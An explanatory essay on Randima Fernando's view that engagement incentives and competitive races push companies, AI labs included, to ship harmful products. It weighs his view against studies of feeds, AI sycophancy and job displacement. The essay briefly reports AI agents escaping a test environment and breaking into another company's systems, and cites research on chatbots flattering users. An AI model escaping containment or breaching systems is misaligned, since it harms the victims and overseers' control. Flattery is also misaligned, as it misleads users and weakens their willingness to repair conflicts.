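# Randima Fernando on how engagement and competition shape the deployment of AI

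## Who is Randima Fernando, and what does he say engagement does to technology?

Randima Fernando, usually known as Randy, is a technologist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US non-profit that advocates for technology that serves its users. He argues that companies release harmful products mainly because of how they earn money and whom they compete with, and much less because bad people run them. He first made this argument about social media, where companies measure success by engagement, meaning how much people click, watch, share or come back. Since 2023 he has also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI).

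### Career and interviews

Fernando was born in Sri Lanka to a Buddhist family. His mother taught him Buddhism, and his father taught him to program when he was about eight. He studied computer science and graphics at Cornell University, then spent seven years at NVIDIA, the maker of graphics chips, managing software projects and writing three books for developers. His work helped programmers get the most out of NVIDIA's chips, which later became the hardware behind the AI products he now warns about. According to the biography in Awakin Calls' *Designing Humane Technology*, he left in 2009 for Mindful Schools, a non-profit that trains teachers to bring mindfulness into classrooms, and became its executive director.

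Fernando met Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, in 2015. When he got in touch again two years later, Harris had just appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes* and needed help, and Fernando began as a volunteer. In 2018 the two of them founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) with Aza Raskin, and Fernando served for a time as its executive director. The 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* made the group's work widely known. CHT turned to AI in 2023 after people inside the industry approached it with their concerns, according to its *The AI Dilemma*. The talk of the same name, dated 9 March 2023, applied the lessons of social media to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio and video). Harris and Raskin gave the talk without Fernando, though he recommends it to listeners.

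Fernando's own views appear mainly in interviews, often with Buddhist or contemplative hosts. The earliest of the main ones is Mind & Life Podcast's *Humane Technology* (2022), which aired on 4 November, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. Fernando and Hübl's *A Supercomputer Pointed At Your Brain* is a conversation with the teacher Thomas Hübl from Hübl's online Collective Trauma Summit (2023), which ran from 26 September to 4 October. Fernando spoke to the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar in November 2023. The latest interview is a call on 15 August 2026, with edited highlights in Awakin Calls' *Bringing the Future Close* (2026).

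### Why he says technology is never neutral

Fernando starts from the Buddhist idea of dependent co-arising when he responds to the common view that technology is neutral and only its use does good or harm. According to this idea, everything arises from conditions and lasts only as long as they do. He gave Lion's Roar the example of a candle flame, which needs a spark, fuel and oxygen, and goes out when one of them runs out.

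He applies the same thinking to the people who build products. On the Mind & Life Podcast, he described how engineers absorb ideas from family, teachers and the surrounding culture, such as the belief that growth is good. Those ideas shape a company's goals, how it measures success and, eventually, the "menu" of options its products show users. No product can show every option to everyone, so somebody decides what comes first, what comes last and what never appears. "The menus are what determine most people's behavior," he said. Products also change their users, who then change the society in which the next engineers grow up. Algorithms that learn from data strengthen this feedback loop because they change with their users' behaviour.

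Taken literally, the Buddhist premise that everything arises from conditions proves little about harm, because it means that no technology is neutral, including Microsoft Word, which Fernando gives as an example of a harmless product that just helps people produce a document. Word differs from a social media feed in who pays, and for what. He calls the feed persuasive technology, the kind that "interacts with the brain and tries to influence your thoughts and behavior". Advertisers pay the company for a change in what people do, and the company builds the product to deliver it. The case for harm therefore covers only products whose makers earn money by changing their users' behaviour. In the Awakin Calls highlights he adds that products have become much more active, which makes them "extra not neutral".

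### From attention to clicks to revenue

The attention economy is the market in which companies compete for people's attention and earn money from it, mostly through advertising. Fernando explains how it works most fully in his conversation with Hübl. A company offers a free service, people give it their attention, and the company sells that attention to advertisers. The user and the company want different things, because the user came to do something and the company earns money by steering them elsewhere. Political campaigns are advertisers too, and they buy attention to win votes.

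A platform holds far more material than anyone could look at, so the company records what each person has clicked, liked and shared, and shows them more of the same. Fernando says this narrows the feed over time and tilts it towards anger, because thoughtful and balanced posts tend to draw fewer clicks. Campaigns that test headlines against each other find that the divisive version wins, so they write more like it. Children see which behaviour gets likes and copy it, learning what he calls a "social physics" the way infants learn about gravity.

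Companies often say they are giving people what they want. Fernando responds with an analogy that he credits to CHT as a group ("one of the analogies we make"). Suppose an AI watches drivers on a highway and notices that they always look at car crashes. It concludes that humans love car crashes and starts filling the world with them. But people look at crashes because danger bears on their survival, so an observer can't infer from this what kind of world they would choose. Fernando says feeds are full of metaphorical car crashes. He considers willpower a weak defence and says even very experienced meditators get caught.

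A company could ask people what they came for and help them do it. Fernando says companies don't because "our time on site would be much shorter", and that "doesn't monetize very well". A firm that tried it alone would also lose ground to its rivals, who quickly copy whatever holds attention, as they did with TikTok's short videos.

This argument contains three claims, and some could be true and others false. People may click on things they do not want. A feed full of such things may make them more hostile and less able to agree on what is true. A company that gave people what they want may lose money. Researchers have tested all three claims to some degree, mostly on Twitter, now called X.

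### What the experiments on social media found

The most direct test of the car-crash analogy comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the posts in random order and asked whether the person wanted to see posts like each one.

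Across all posts, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so this is tiny.) But they rated its choices of political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political posts were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the algorithm's selection left readers feeling worse about the opposing party. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the engagement-based feed kept people on the site for longer. So the gap Fernando describes does exist, at least in politics, because the feed kept people on the site partly by showing them posts they said they would rather not see. There is little sign of the gap outside politics.

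An economist might object that what people do is better evidence of their wishes than what they tell a survey, since respondents like to sound high-minded, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that convention. Their results also suggest that asking people what they want may not fix the feed. When they re-ranked each person's posts by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell, but largely because posts from the other party dropped out. People asked for less abuse of their own side, while hostility towards the other party stayed about the same.

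A newer study helps identify which clicks are a poor guide to what people value. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and measured which values appeared in the posts on their feeds. Posts from the accounts people chose to follow matched their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts ran slightly against their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

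Likes and reposts fit people's values well, but replies did not, probably because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Fernando tends to speak of clicks, likes and shares as one thing. If Epstein and colleagues are right, much of the trouble comes from which signals a company counts, and a company can change that without giving up engagement altogether. The researchers have not yet shown that replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual behaviour come from just 149 people.

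Testing whether such feeds make people more hostile requires an experiment that changes the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran one on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without the company's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including contempt for the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that showed at least four. After three days of ordinary use, some participants had flagged posts pushed far down their feed for a week, while others had extra flagged posts added. Control groups kept their usual feed.

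In the preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) measured feelings toward the opposing party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the opposing party by 2.1 degrees, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5. The researchers compare changes of this size with roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, which is a lot for one week, though nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Anger and sadness also changed by about four to five points in 100 while people were scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no difference in emotions.

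Engagement hardly changed, which is the finding that fits Fernando's argument worst. Time on the site, reposts and likes showed no statistically significant change. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than moderate ones, which counts against his claim that outrage gets the most clicks. However, likes and reposts did fall a little when hostile posts disappeared and rise a little when they multiplied, as he would predict. A much larger trial might find a real effect, though Piccardi and colleagues expect it would be small. A company could apparently remove some of the worst material without losing much engagement.

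Older and larger experiments point to weaker effects on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, a team led by Andrew Guess worked with Facebook and Instagram to test the effect of replacing users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The results, published in 2023, showed no significant effect on polarization over periods of up to three months. The two findings are compatible because a chronological feed still carries whatever hostile posts a person's contacts write, whereas the X experiment targeted those posts, and did so among people who already saw a fair amount of politics. As Milli and colleagues point out, the 2020 design also could not capture slower changes, such as writers learning to produce whatever the algorithm rewards. Fernando cares most about these slow changes, and he may be right about them, but experiments lasting a few weeks or months can't show whether he is.

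Fernando's own evidence on division is weaker than any of this. On the Mind & Life Podcast, he cited a More in Common study of the "perception gap", the distance between what people think their political opponents believe and what those opponents actually believe. The gap was 1.6 times larger among people who had shared political content on social media in the past year. He took this as a sign that social media divides people, but people who already had a distorted picture of the other side may be more likely to share political content.

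Serving people's wishes is more likely to reduce revenue over a day than over a year. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts across seven large platforms agreed that adding survey answers to the ranking can lead more users to keep coming back. Many platforms already do this, but sparingly, partly because they have far fewer survey answers than clicks. An advertising business also still has reason to hesitate over any change that shortens visits.

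### Does the argument carry over to AI assistants?

Fernando and his CHT colleagues call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because learning algorithms were already choosing what billions of people saw. They call generative AI the "second contact". It writes material itself and talks back, whereas the social media algorithms sorted posts that people had written. Fernando told Hübl that nobody clearly foresaw the later effects of social media, but that some of the ways generative AI can go wrong are visible in advance.

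Fernando told Lion's Roar that even a private, polite and compassionate chatbot could harm a child who talked to it a great deal, because the child would get too little practice with people, who are harder work. In the 2026 Awakin Calls highlights, he warns that if a user brings up a personal vendetta, the chatbot will "engage very willingly". He still finds chatbots useful for questions about Buddhist practice, since few people have regular access to a good teacher, and he advises keeping the chats short and on topic.

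The step about time on site does not automatically apply to chatbots, because it depends on who pays. When Fernando spoke to Lion's Roar, the best chatbot available was, in his judgement, GPT-4 through ChatGPT's paid plan. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who gets an answer in one minute and leaves pays the same as one who stays for an hour, and costs less to serve. If advertising pays for the assistant, the company is in the same position as a social media platform, because a longer conversation has more room for adverts. Either way, the company needs people to come back, so it has a reason to please them.

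Pleasing users can itself do damage. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them. They first tested 11 models then in use and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than humans did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these writers was, but on average the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of the posts. How much a model flatters depends on how its developer trained it, so these figures apply to the models of 2025.

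Two experiments with 1,604 people then tested the effects of flattery. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a written dispute and read either a flattering answer or one that matched the human verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that researchers had set either to flatter them or not to. These live chats resemble the vendetta case Fernando describes, though they are milder. Afterwards, those who had used the flattering bot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects in the imagined disputes were two to three times as large. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

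People in both experiments rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the bot more and said they were more willing to use it again. But each person saw only one kind of answer, and someone who saw both might well pick the franker one. The experiments also didn't show whether people would return.

Cheng and colleagues' result both supports and changes Fernando's argument. On Twitter, what people clicked on differed from what they said they wanted, and Fernando suggested asking them what they want. When Cheng and colleagues asked, people favoured the bot that left them less inclined to apologise. Developers tune their models partly on ratings of this kind, so a model can learn to flatter even without advertisers.

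## Why does he think AI companies release products too soon?

If users like being flattered, a developer that trains its chatbot to be franker may lose them to a rival whose chatbot still flatters them. Fernando thinks this kind of competition explains most of what goes wrong in technology. He calls it a "multipolar trap" or, more often, a "race to the bottom".

### How the race works

On the Mind & Life Podcast, he described how competition pushes companies to cause harm. In theory, companies compete to give customers a better product, and rules stop them from hurting anyone. Then one company finds a way to profit from a harm that the rules don't cover, and its rivals lose customers until they do the same. None of them pays for the damage, which ends up on "society's balance sheet" and falls mostly on people with little power, children and people who haven't been born yet. Economists call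 such a cost an externality because it falls on people other than the product's maker and buyer. Companies keep competing this way until somebody changes the rules.

Fernando's best example is short video. TikTok arrived with 15-second clips that played one after another, so viewers were watching the next one before deciding whether they wanted it. Instagram then launched Reels and YouTube launched Shorts. In his conversation with Hübl, he imagined the meetings behind those launches, where executives saw their market share slipping and wanted a very short video format shipped as soon as possible. The viewers' lost attention counts as an externality because advertisers are the buyers.

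The copying certainly happened, but it is less certain that it did harm, since Fernando cites no study for his claim that short clips train people to have shorter attention spans. Companies also copy features that people simply enjoy, and an outsider would see much the same pattern. Calling something a race to the bottom therefore requires separate evidence that the copied feature does harm.

When he turned to AI in 2023, Fernando told Lion's Roar that companies were "rushing to roll out" image, audio and video generators. He said they were competing for market share without considering what happens when a photo or recording no longer proves anything. The externality is clearer with these generators than with short video, because the person shown in a fake video neither made nor bought the generator.

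In his conversation with Hübl, Fernando said that "every company now", not just those that build AI, is racing to deploy it and maximise revenue "without stopping to assess the harms". He considers the economy already extractive, meaning that it uses up things like oil and human attention faster than they can recover. He thinks AI puts that extraction "on overdrive" because it speeds up whatever companies were already doing. One of his examples is an employer who finds that AI can do most of a job and keeps one worker out of four. He also expects AI to help with medicine and clean energy, but objects that businesses will mostly use it for what is already profitable.

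### An example with two labs

Fernando describes the trap without numbers. The following example, which is not his, uses invented figures to make the logic easier to check.

Two labs each have a new model almost ready. Each can wait until it has tested the model properly, or release it early. Every early release does 3 units of harm to the public.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B ships early |
|---|---|---|
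| **Lab A waits** | A earns 3, B earns 3, public loses 0 | A earns 1, B earns 4, public loses 3 |
| **Lab A ships early** | A earns 4, B earns 1, public loses 3 | A earns 2, B earns 2, public loses 6 |

If Lab B waits, Lab A earns 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If Lab B ships, Lab A earns 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting. So whatever Lab B does, Lab A earns more by shipping, and the same is true for Lab B. Both ship and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term in its 2026 headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

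When the labs race, they lose 2 in total and the public loses 6, but only their own loss gives them a reason to stop. If each lab had to pay for the 3 in public harm caused by its own early release, waiting would be the better choice in every case. The liability rules Fernando supports are based on this idea.

The result assumes, among other things, that the labs choose only once. If they face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did, each can threaten to ship early in every later round once the other does. Being the first to ship early would then gain a lab 1 now and lose it 1 in every later round. That isn't worth it if the lab values the next round's earnings at least half as much as this round's.

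Releasing first also has to earn more than waiting. If a lab that released early on its own had a product so faulty that it earned 2.5 instead of 4, each lab would prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to wait too. The problem would then be trust. Finally, the 3 is a net loss to the public. If people gain more from having the product early than they lose, the race is good for them.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) studied a more detailed race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In their model, developers work towards a large prize over many rounds. Those that skip safety precautions move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains, and developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, and the prize is far larger than anything earned on the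 way. If the risk of disaster is above about 78%, developers take precautions without any outside pressure. If it is below about 33%, developers as a group do better by skipping them. Between those figures, developers skip precautions even though they would all be better off taking them.

In that model, reckless developers are harmed by the disasters they cause, but in the two-lab example the harm falls on the public, so even a very high risk wouldn't slow the labs down. Fernando's argument therefore depends on the harm being large and falling mostly on other people, as well as on companies racing.

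### Incentives or bad people?

Fernando partly excuses company leaders for bad behavior driven by competition. He told Lion's Roar that the conversation should be about "misaligned systems and misaligned incentives more than bad people", and said individuals pass through the top jobs as "placeholders". But he added that whoever holds the job is still responsible "in certain ways". On the Mind & Life Podcast, he said many people inside the big technology companies agree with his criticism but can't act on it, because the chief executive answers to the board, the board answers to shareholders, and the shareholders want the stock price to rise.

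He sounded harsher in August 2026. In the Awakin Calls highlights, he says that blaming the system "doesn't mean there aren't bad people or people making bad choices". His example is Facebook, where, according to whistleblowers, warnings reached the leaders and they repeatedly chose not to act. He says some of these decisions "were just bad choices" and that fixing the problems wouldn't have cost much revenue. He admits he struggles to feel compassion for the people responsible.

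The two views are compatible if they explain different decisions. Incentives deserve most of the blame when a company would lose a large part of its market by doing the right thing. If it would lose almost nothing, competition can't be the reason, and whoever made the decision is to blame. Some fixes do seem to involve little loss. In the experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down people's feeds, and engagement hardly changed. This weakens Fernando's general argument, because nobody can blame a particular harm on competition without showing that the company would have lost a lot by avoiding it.

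He blurs the distinction when he says that whoever was at the top of Facebook would have made the same choice "again and again". If a fix is cheap and every possible leader would still refuse it, something other than revenue must be stopping them. The causes he listed for Lion's Roar included power, status, cultural conditioning and the thrill of discovery, along with wealth and competition. He may be right about all of them, but a "system" that broad can explain almost any decision after the fact. His narrower claim about money and rivals is easier to test.

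### Labs that say they want to slow down

During 2026, people who run AI labs began to describe their position much as Fernando does. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with no brake, saying "all I have is a gas pedal" (Quartz, 2026). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

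Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made the connection to commercial pressure in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage Lockwood quotes, Amodei writes that the race will make it "increasingly hard to focus on" the risks of AI that acts on its own, and that "the only solution is legislation".

Statements like these are weaker evidence than they look, because a lab gives up nothing by saying it would slow down if everyone else did. Blaming competition also gives the lab an excuse for its own speed. Fernando told Hübl's audience that incentives "reveal much more about behavior than words". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic made its June appeal days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

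The labs' actions are more informative, and OpenAI's record is mixed. In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, at about the same time.

But OpenAI had also slowed down at least once. Over the summer, its agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its development work. In the two-lab example, no lab would ever stop on its own, but the break-in gave OpenAI its own reasons to pause because it threatened the company's reputation and exposed it to legal trouble. Pachocki is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing,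 "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace."

### The antitrust dispute

The obvious way out of the trap is for the labs to agree to wait. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging them to do that. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei knew that antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, could be an obstacle, so he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said the labs didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

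Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies behind them in a federal court in California, and asked to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the leaders' statements were an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down, which they say replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may lobby for regulation or an exemption.

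The two-lab example helps explain why their complaint deserves an answer. When the labs agree to wait, each earns 3 instead of 2. Companies that earn more by agreeing to deliver less are behaving like a cartel, and they earn the same whether they are protecting the public or cheating it. Which they are doing depends on how much harm an early release would do, and the labs are not neutral judges of that.

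But under the subscribers' alternative, each company would slow down alone, and in the trap a lab that waits while its rival ships earns only 1. If Fernando is right, the government has to change the rules or permit a supervised agreement. Neither looked likely in September. President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

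### How much choice do companies have?

In the two-lab example, each lab has only two options, and one is always better for the lab. Real companies make many smaller decisions about a product. Competition may determine some of these decisions and leave companies free to make the others.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders think developers have room to choose how they train their models. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), they say the big developers have worked hard to stop models from mixing up facts or falling for silly tricks, but still train them to flatter people and sound sure of themselves. Schneier and Sanders call this a choice and think better training could fix it. Fernando's theory offers another explanation, since a lab gains customers by fixing mistakes but may lose them by flattering less.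 Both explanations could be right if labs can train franker models but expect to lose money by doing so.

They treat questions such as who benefits from AI and who pays for its energy separately, as problems of capitalism. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or it could let a clinic give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. The technology is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on market incentives. They also point to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on existing public computers, with licensed data and hydropower. Its developers had no profits to maximise, so it shows that AI can be built under other incentives, but not that it could win customers from the competing AI companies.

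Up to this point Schneier and Sanders largely agree with Fernando, but they oppose slowing AI down. They think China's success with freely available models makes any pledge to scale back futile, since a deal between some developers doesn't bind the rest. They would rather make companies pay their energy and environmental costs, tax their profits and strongly enforce antitrust law. Fernando also wants companies to pay for their harms, but in the Awakin Calls highlights he rejects moving fast and repairing the damage later. He says some things, such as a society's ability to work out what is true, are "really hard to repair if you break" them. Much of the disagreement over speed therefore depends on which harms people can undo.

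### Do the critics have incentives of their own?

Fernando tells people to look for the incentives behind a product, and others have done the same with warnings like his. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, describe two ways to profit from fear of AI. In "Panic-as-a-Business", campaigners warn that AI will wipe out humanity and call for resources to prevent it. In "AI Panic Marketing", companies talk up the danger of their own products to make them sound powerful. The media also benefit. An editor at the *Guardian* said its article on AI's worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as the one on the best cases. The three authors fear that alarmed politicians will pass rules that block useful inventions.

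One of their examples of extreme rhetoric is a *New York Times* essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned that AI "could rapidly eat the whole of human culture". Fernando did not co-write it, and in his interviews he talks far more about jobs, fake videos and attention than about extinction. But his own theory makes the objection hard for him to dismiss. On the Mind & Life Podcast, he said that anyone who wants to share an idea has to "win in the attention economy" first. If angry posts get more attention than thoughtful ones, frightening warnings should get more than careful ones, and advocacy groups are competing for attention too. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses some organisations of surveying the public to find out which messages work best against AI. Fernando criticises political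 campaigns for much the same practice.

The critics' opponents have interests too, since Thierer and Barkley work for think tanks that favour light regulation. Motives don't show whether a warning is true, so it makes more sense to compare the warnings with what happened. Fernando told Lion's Roar in 2023 that AI would displace "hundreds of millions of people" from their jobs "over the next few years". Nothing on that scale had happened by the end of 2026. He may only have been early, but he gave no estimate of his uncertainty. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues complain about this kind of large, confident forecast.

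## How does he describe the gap between AI's power and our ability to use it wisely?

Fernando bases his forecasts on the idea that technology improves much faster than people and laws can adapt. He often introduces it with a remark by the biologist E. O. Wilson: "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". Wilson said this at a Harvard event in September 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*. The moderator had asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years, and Wilson began his answer with "Yes, if we are honest and smart", which Fernando leaves out when he quotes him.

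### Emotions, institutions and technology

The emotions let products exploit people. On the Mind & Life Podcast, Fernando gave the example of the craving for fat and sugar, which helped people survive when food was scarce and now helps fast-food companies sell burgers. The institutions don't stop this because companies find harms that the old rules don't cover. Technology is "the great accelerator" because it speeds up whatever people are already doing. People in the 1990s had the same emotions and much the same institutions, but he thinks their technology was too weak to do as much damage.

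To show how much has changed, he said computers had become about a trillion times more powerful since the 1960s. He was using a common version of Moore's law, in which computing power doubles every 18 months. That makes 40 doublings in 60 years, an increase of about 1.1 trillion times, so his arithmetic is right. But the result depends heavily on the doubling time. Gordon Moore forecast in 1975 that the number of components on a chip would double every two years. At that rate, 60 years would bring 30 doublings, an increase of about 1.1 billion times, roughly a thousandth as much.

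His argument holds either way, because you can't infer much about harm from the size of the gain. He pointed out that nobody minded when hard disks went from four megabytes to eight. Problems start when a machine passes some human limit.

The mismatch between technology and institutions is often called the governance gap. On the August 2026 call, a host credited the lawyer Preeta Bansal with the idea that technology grows exponentially while governance grows linearly, so the gap widens every year. In the Awakin Calls highlights, Fernando agrees "completely" and adds that the gap also widens because companies constantly release new versions and industries often gain influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate them.

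The image is useful but hard to test, because nobody has a unit for measuring governance as they do for computing power. Laws also don't always have to grow with technology. A rule that makes companies pay for injuries can cover both weak and powerful products, at least until a product changes so fast that a court can't work out what caused the injury.

The Center for Humane Technology uses a related term, the "wisdom gap", for the distance between how complex the world's problems are and how well people can make sense of them. In the group's *What Is Humane Technology?* (2022), Harris describes this gap, while Fernando talks about the group's online course.

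### Two thresholds

On the Mind & Life Podcast, Fernando described two points at which technology becomes dangerous: when it exceeds human capability and can do people's work, and when it exceeds human vulnerability, meaning it can use people's own nature against them. He thought technology had already passed both when he recorded the interview in September 2022. His evidence on capability included image generators such as DALL·E 2 and AI that could write poetry and computer programs. His evidence on vulnerability was mainly social media.

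He shares this idea with his co-founders. Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019 that people had worried about machines overwhelming human strengths but missed "this earlier point when technology hacks human weaknesses". In the Center for Humane Technology's June 2026 podcast *What Do We Mean by Humane Tech?*, Raskin explains the thresholds, even though Fernando is the guest.

In 2022 Fernando thought the attack on human vulnerability had caused "a lot more problems" so far. It had been going on for about 15 years, and it damaged the attention and judgement that people would need to deal with machines taking their jobs. He also thought that even if somebody fixed every product overnight, people would still have the habits they had learned from those products.

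"Threshold" may be the wrong word for vulnerability, though. Harris told the senators that he first learned to exploit the weaknesses of the human mind as a child, by doing magic tricks. Casinos and advertisers exploited those weaknesses long before social media. Social media companies differ in scale, because they can test their methods on billions of people and adjust them to each one.

AI has also become much more capable since 2022, when Fernando put its programming at "a mid-competitive level". *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment (Tawil, 2026), describes an OpenAI test built from real professional tasks that took an average of seven hours. On 220 of the tasks, expert judges preferred the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, or called it a tie, 83% of the time.

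### Has AI displaced hundreds of millions of people?

Fernando forecast in 2023 that AI would displace hundreds of millions of people. He told Lion's Roar that AI will of course create jobs, as executives say, but that they "don't talk about the net".

Hundreds of millions means at least 200 million, or about one in 18 of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. He listed customer service first among the jobs at risk, so call centres are a fair place to look for losses. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the workforce data company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

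That is a real change, and it fits his prediction about where the pressure would come, but not the size of his forecast. One in 18 is 5.6%, so the world's whole workforce would have had to shrink by a larger percentage than call centre employment has. Some of the harm doesn't show up in headcounts, because people can lose one job and find a worse one. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

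Some of the outsourcing industry is still growing. Firms in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, after adding about 60,000 that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports an argument that AI is expanding offshore call centres by making their workers more productive. It also reports that the United States now has 10% more radiologists, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that machines would replace them.

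The dispute is largely about demand. Suppose AI lets one worker do the work of four. If customers want no more than before, three of the four jobs disappear, as Fernando describes. If lower prices double demand, two jobs remain, and if demand quadruples, all four do. Tawil makes a similar point with supermarket checkouts, where one employee watching four machines replaces four cashiers because shoppers don't buy more groceries when the till is automatic. Fernando's forecast assumes that most office work is more like checkouts than radiology, and he doesn't explain why.

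Tawil sorts the experts into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the patient expect slow change over several decades, and the excited expect more new jobs than lost ones. Fernando belongs with the alarmed. That group's best evidence is a Stanford study that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Other researchers dispute that AI was the cause. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) also finds slower employment growth in the most exposed occupations, but that is much milder than mass displacement.

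The patient group has lost one of its better arguments since Tawil wrote. In March 2026 the best AI system matched human professionals on only 4.17% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. In November Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The case for patience now depends more on how unreliable AI is and how slowly employers reorganise. Fernando's forecast was badly wrong about timing, but the gap between what AI can do and its effect on jobs so far is a poor reason to assume he will continue to be wrong.

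### Why he thinks the order matters

Fernando expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and energy, but he told Hübl that "there's an order to these things". He compared the challenge to a doorway, where society will reach the benefits on the other side only if it gets through with its sense-making (its ability to work out what is true and what matters) intact.

His reasoning starts from how democracy is supposed to work. People take in information, decide what is true and what they care about, and vote accordingly. Sharing AI's benefits and repairing its harms both require such decisions. But companies competing to release AI early are making those decisions harder, because people now doubt photos and recordings even when someone can prove they are genuine. Fernando also told Lion's Roar that developers can easily tune chatbots for different audiences, so each group may consult its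 own "oracle" and get answers that contradict everyone else's.

Fernando puts sense-making ahead of other problems because people can repair most damage if they agree that it happened, but damage to sense-making takes away that agreement. He says in the Awakin Calls highlights that "you need epistemology to fix things", epistemology being the study of how we know what is true.

Fernando gave evidence against his own argument on the Mind & Life Podcast, where he said that infant mortality was the lowest it had ever been and that more people than ever had escaped poverty. By his account, persuasive technology had by then been damaging sense-making for 15 years. Medicine can evidently advance while public debate gets worse, probably because researchers have their own ways of checking facts, such as clinical trials. His argument is stronger for benefits that depend on public trust. Scientists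 developed Covid-19 vaccines within a year, amid bitter public disagreement, but distrust then kept many people from taking them.

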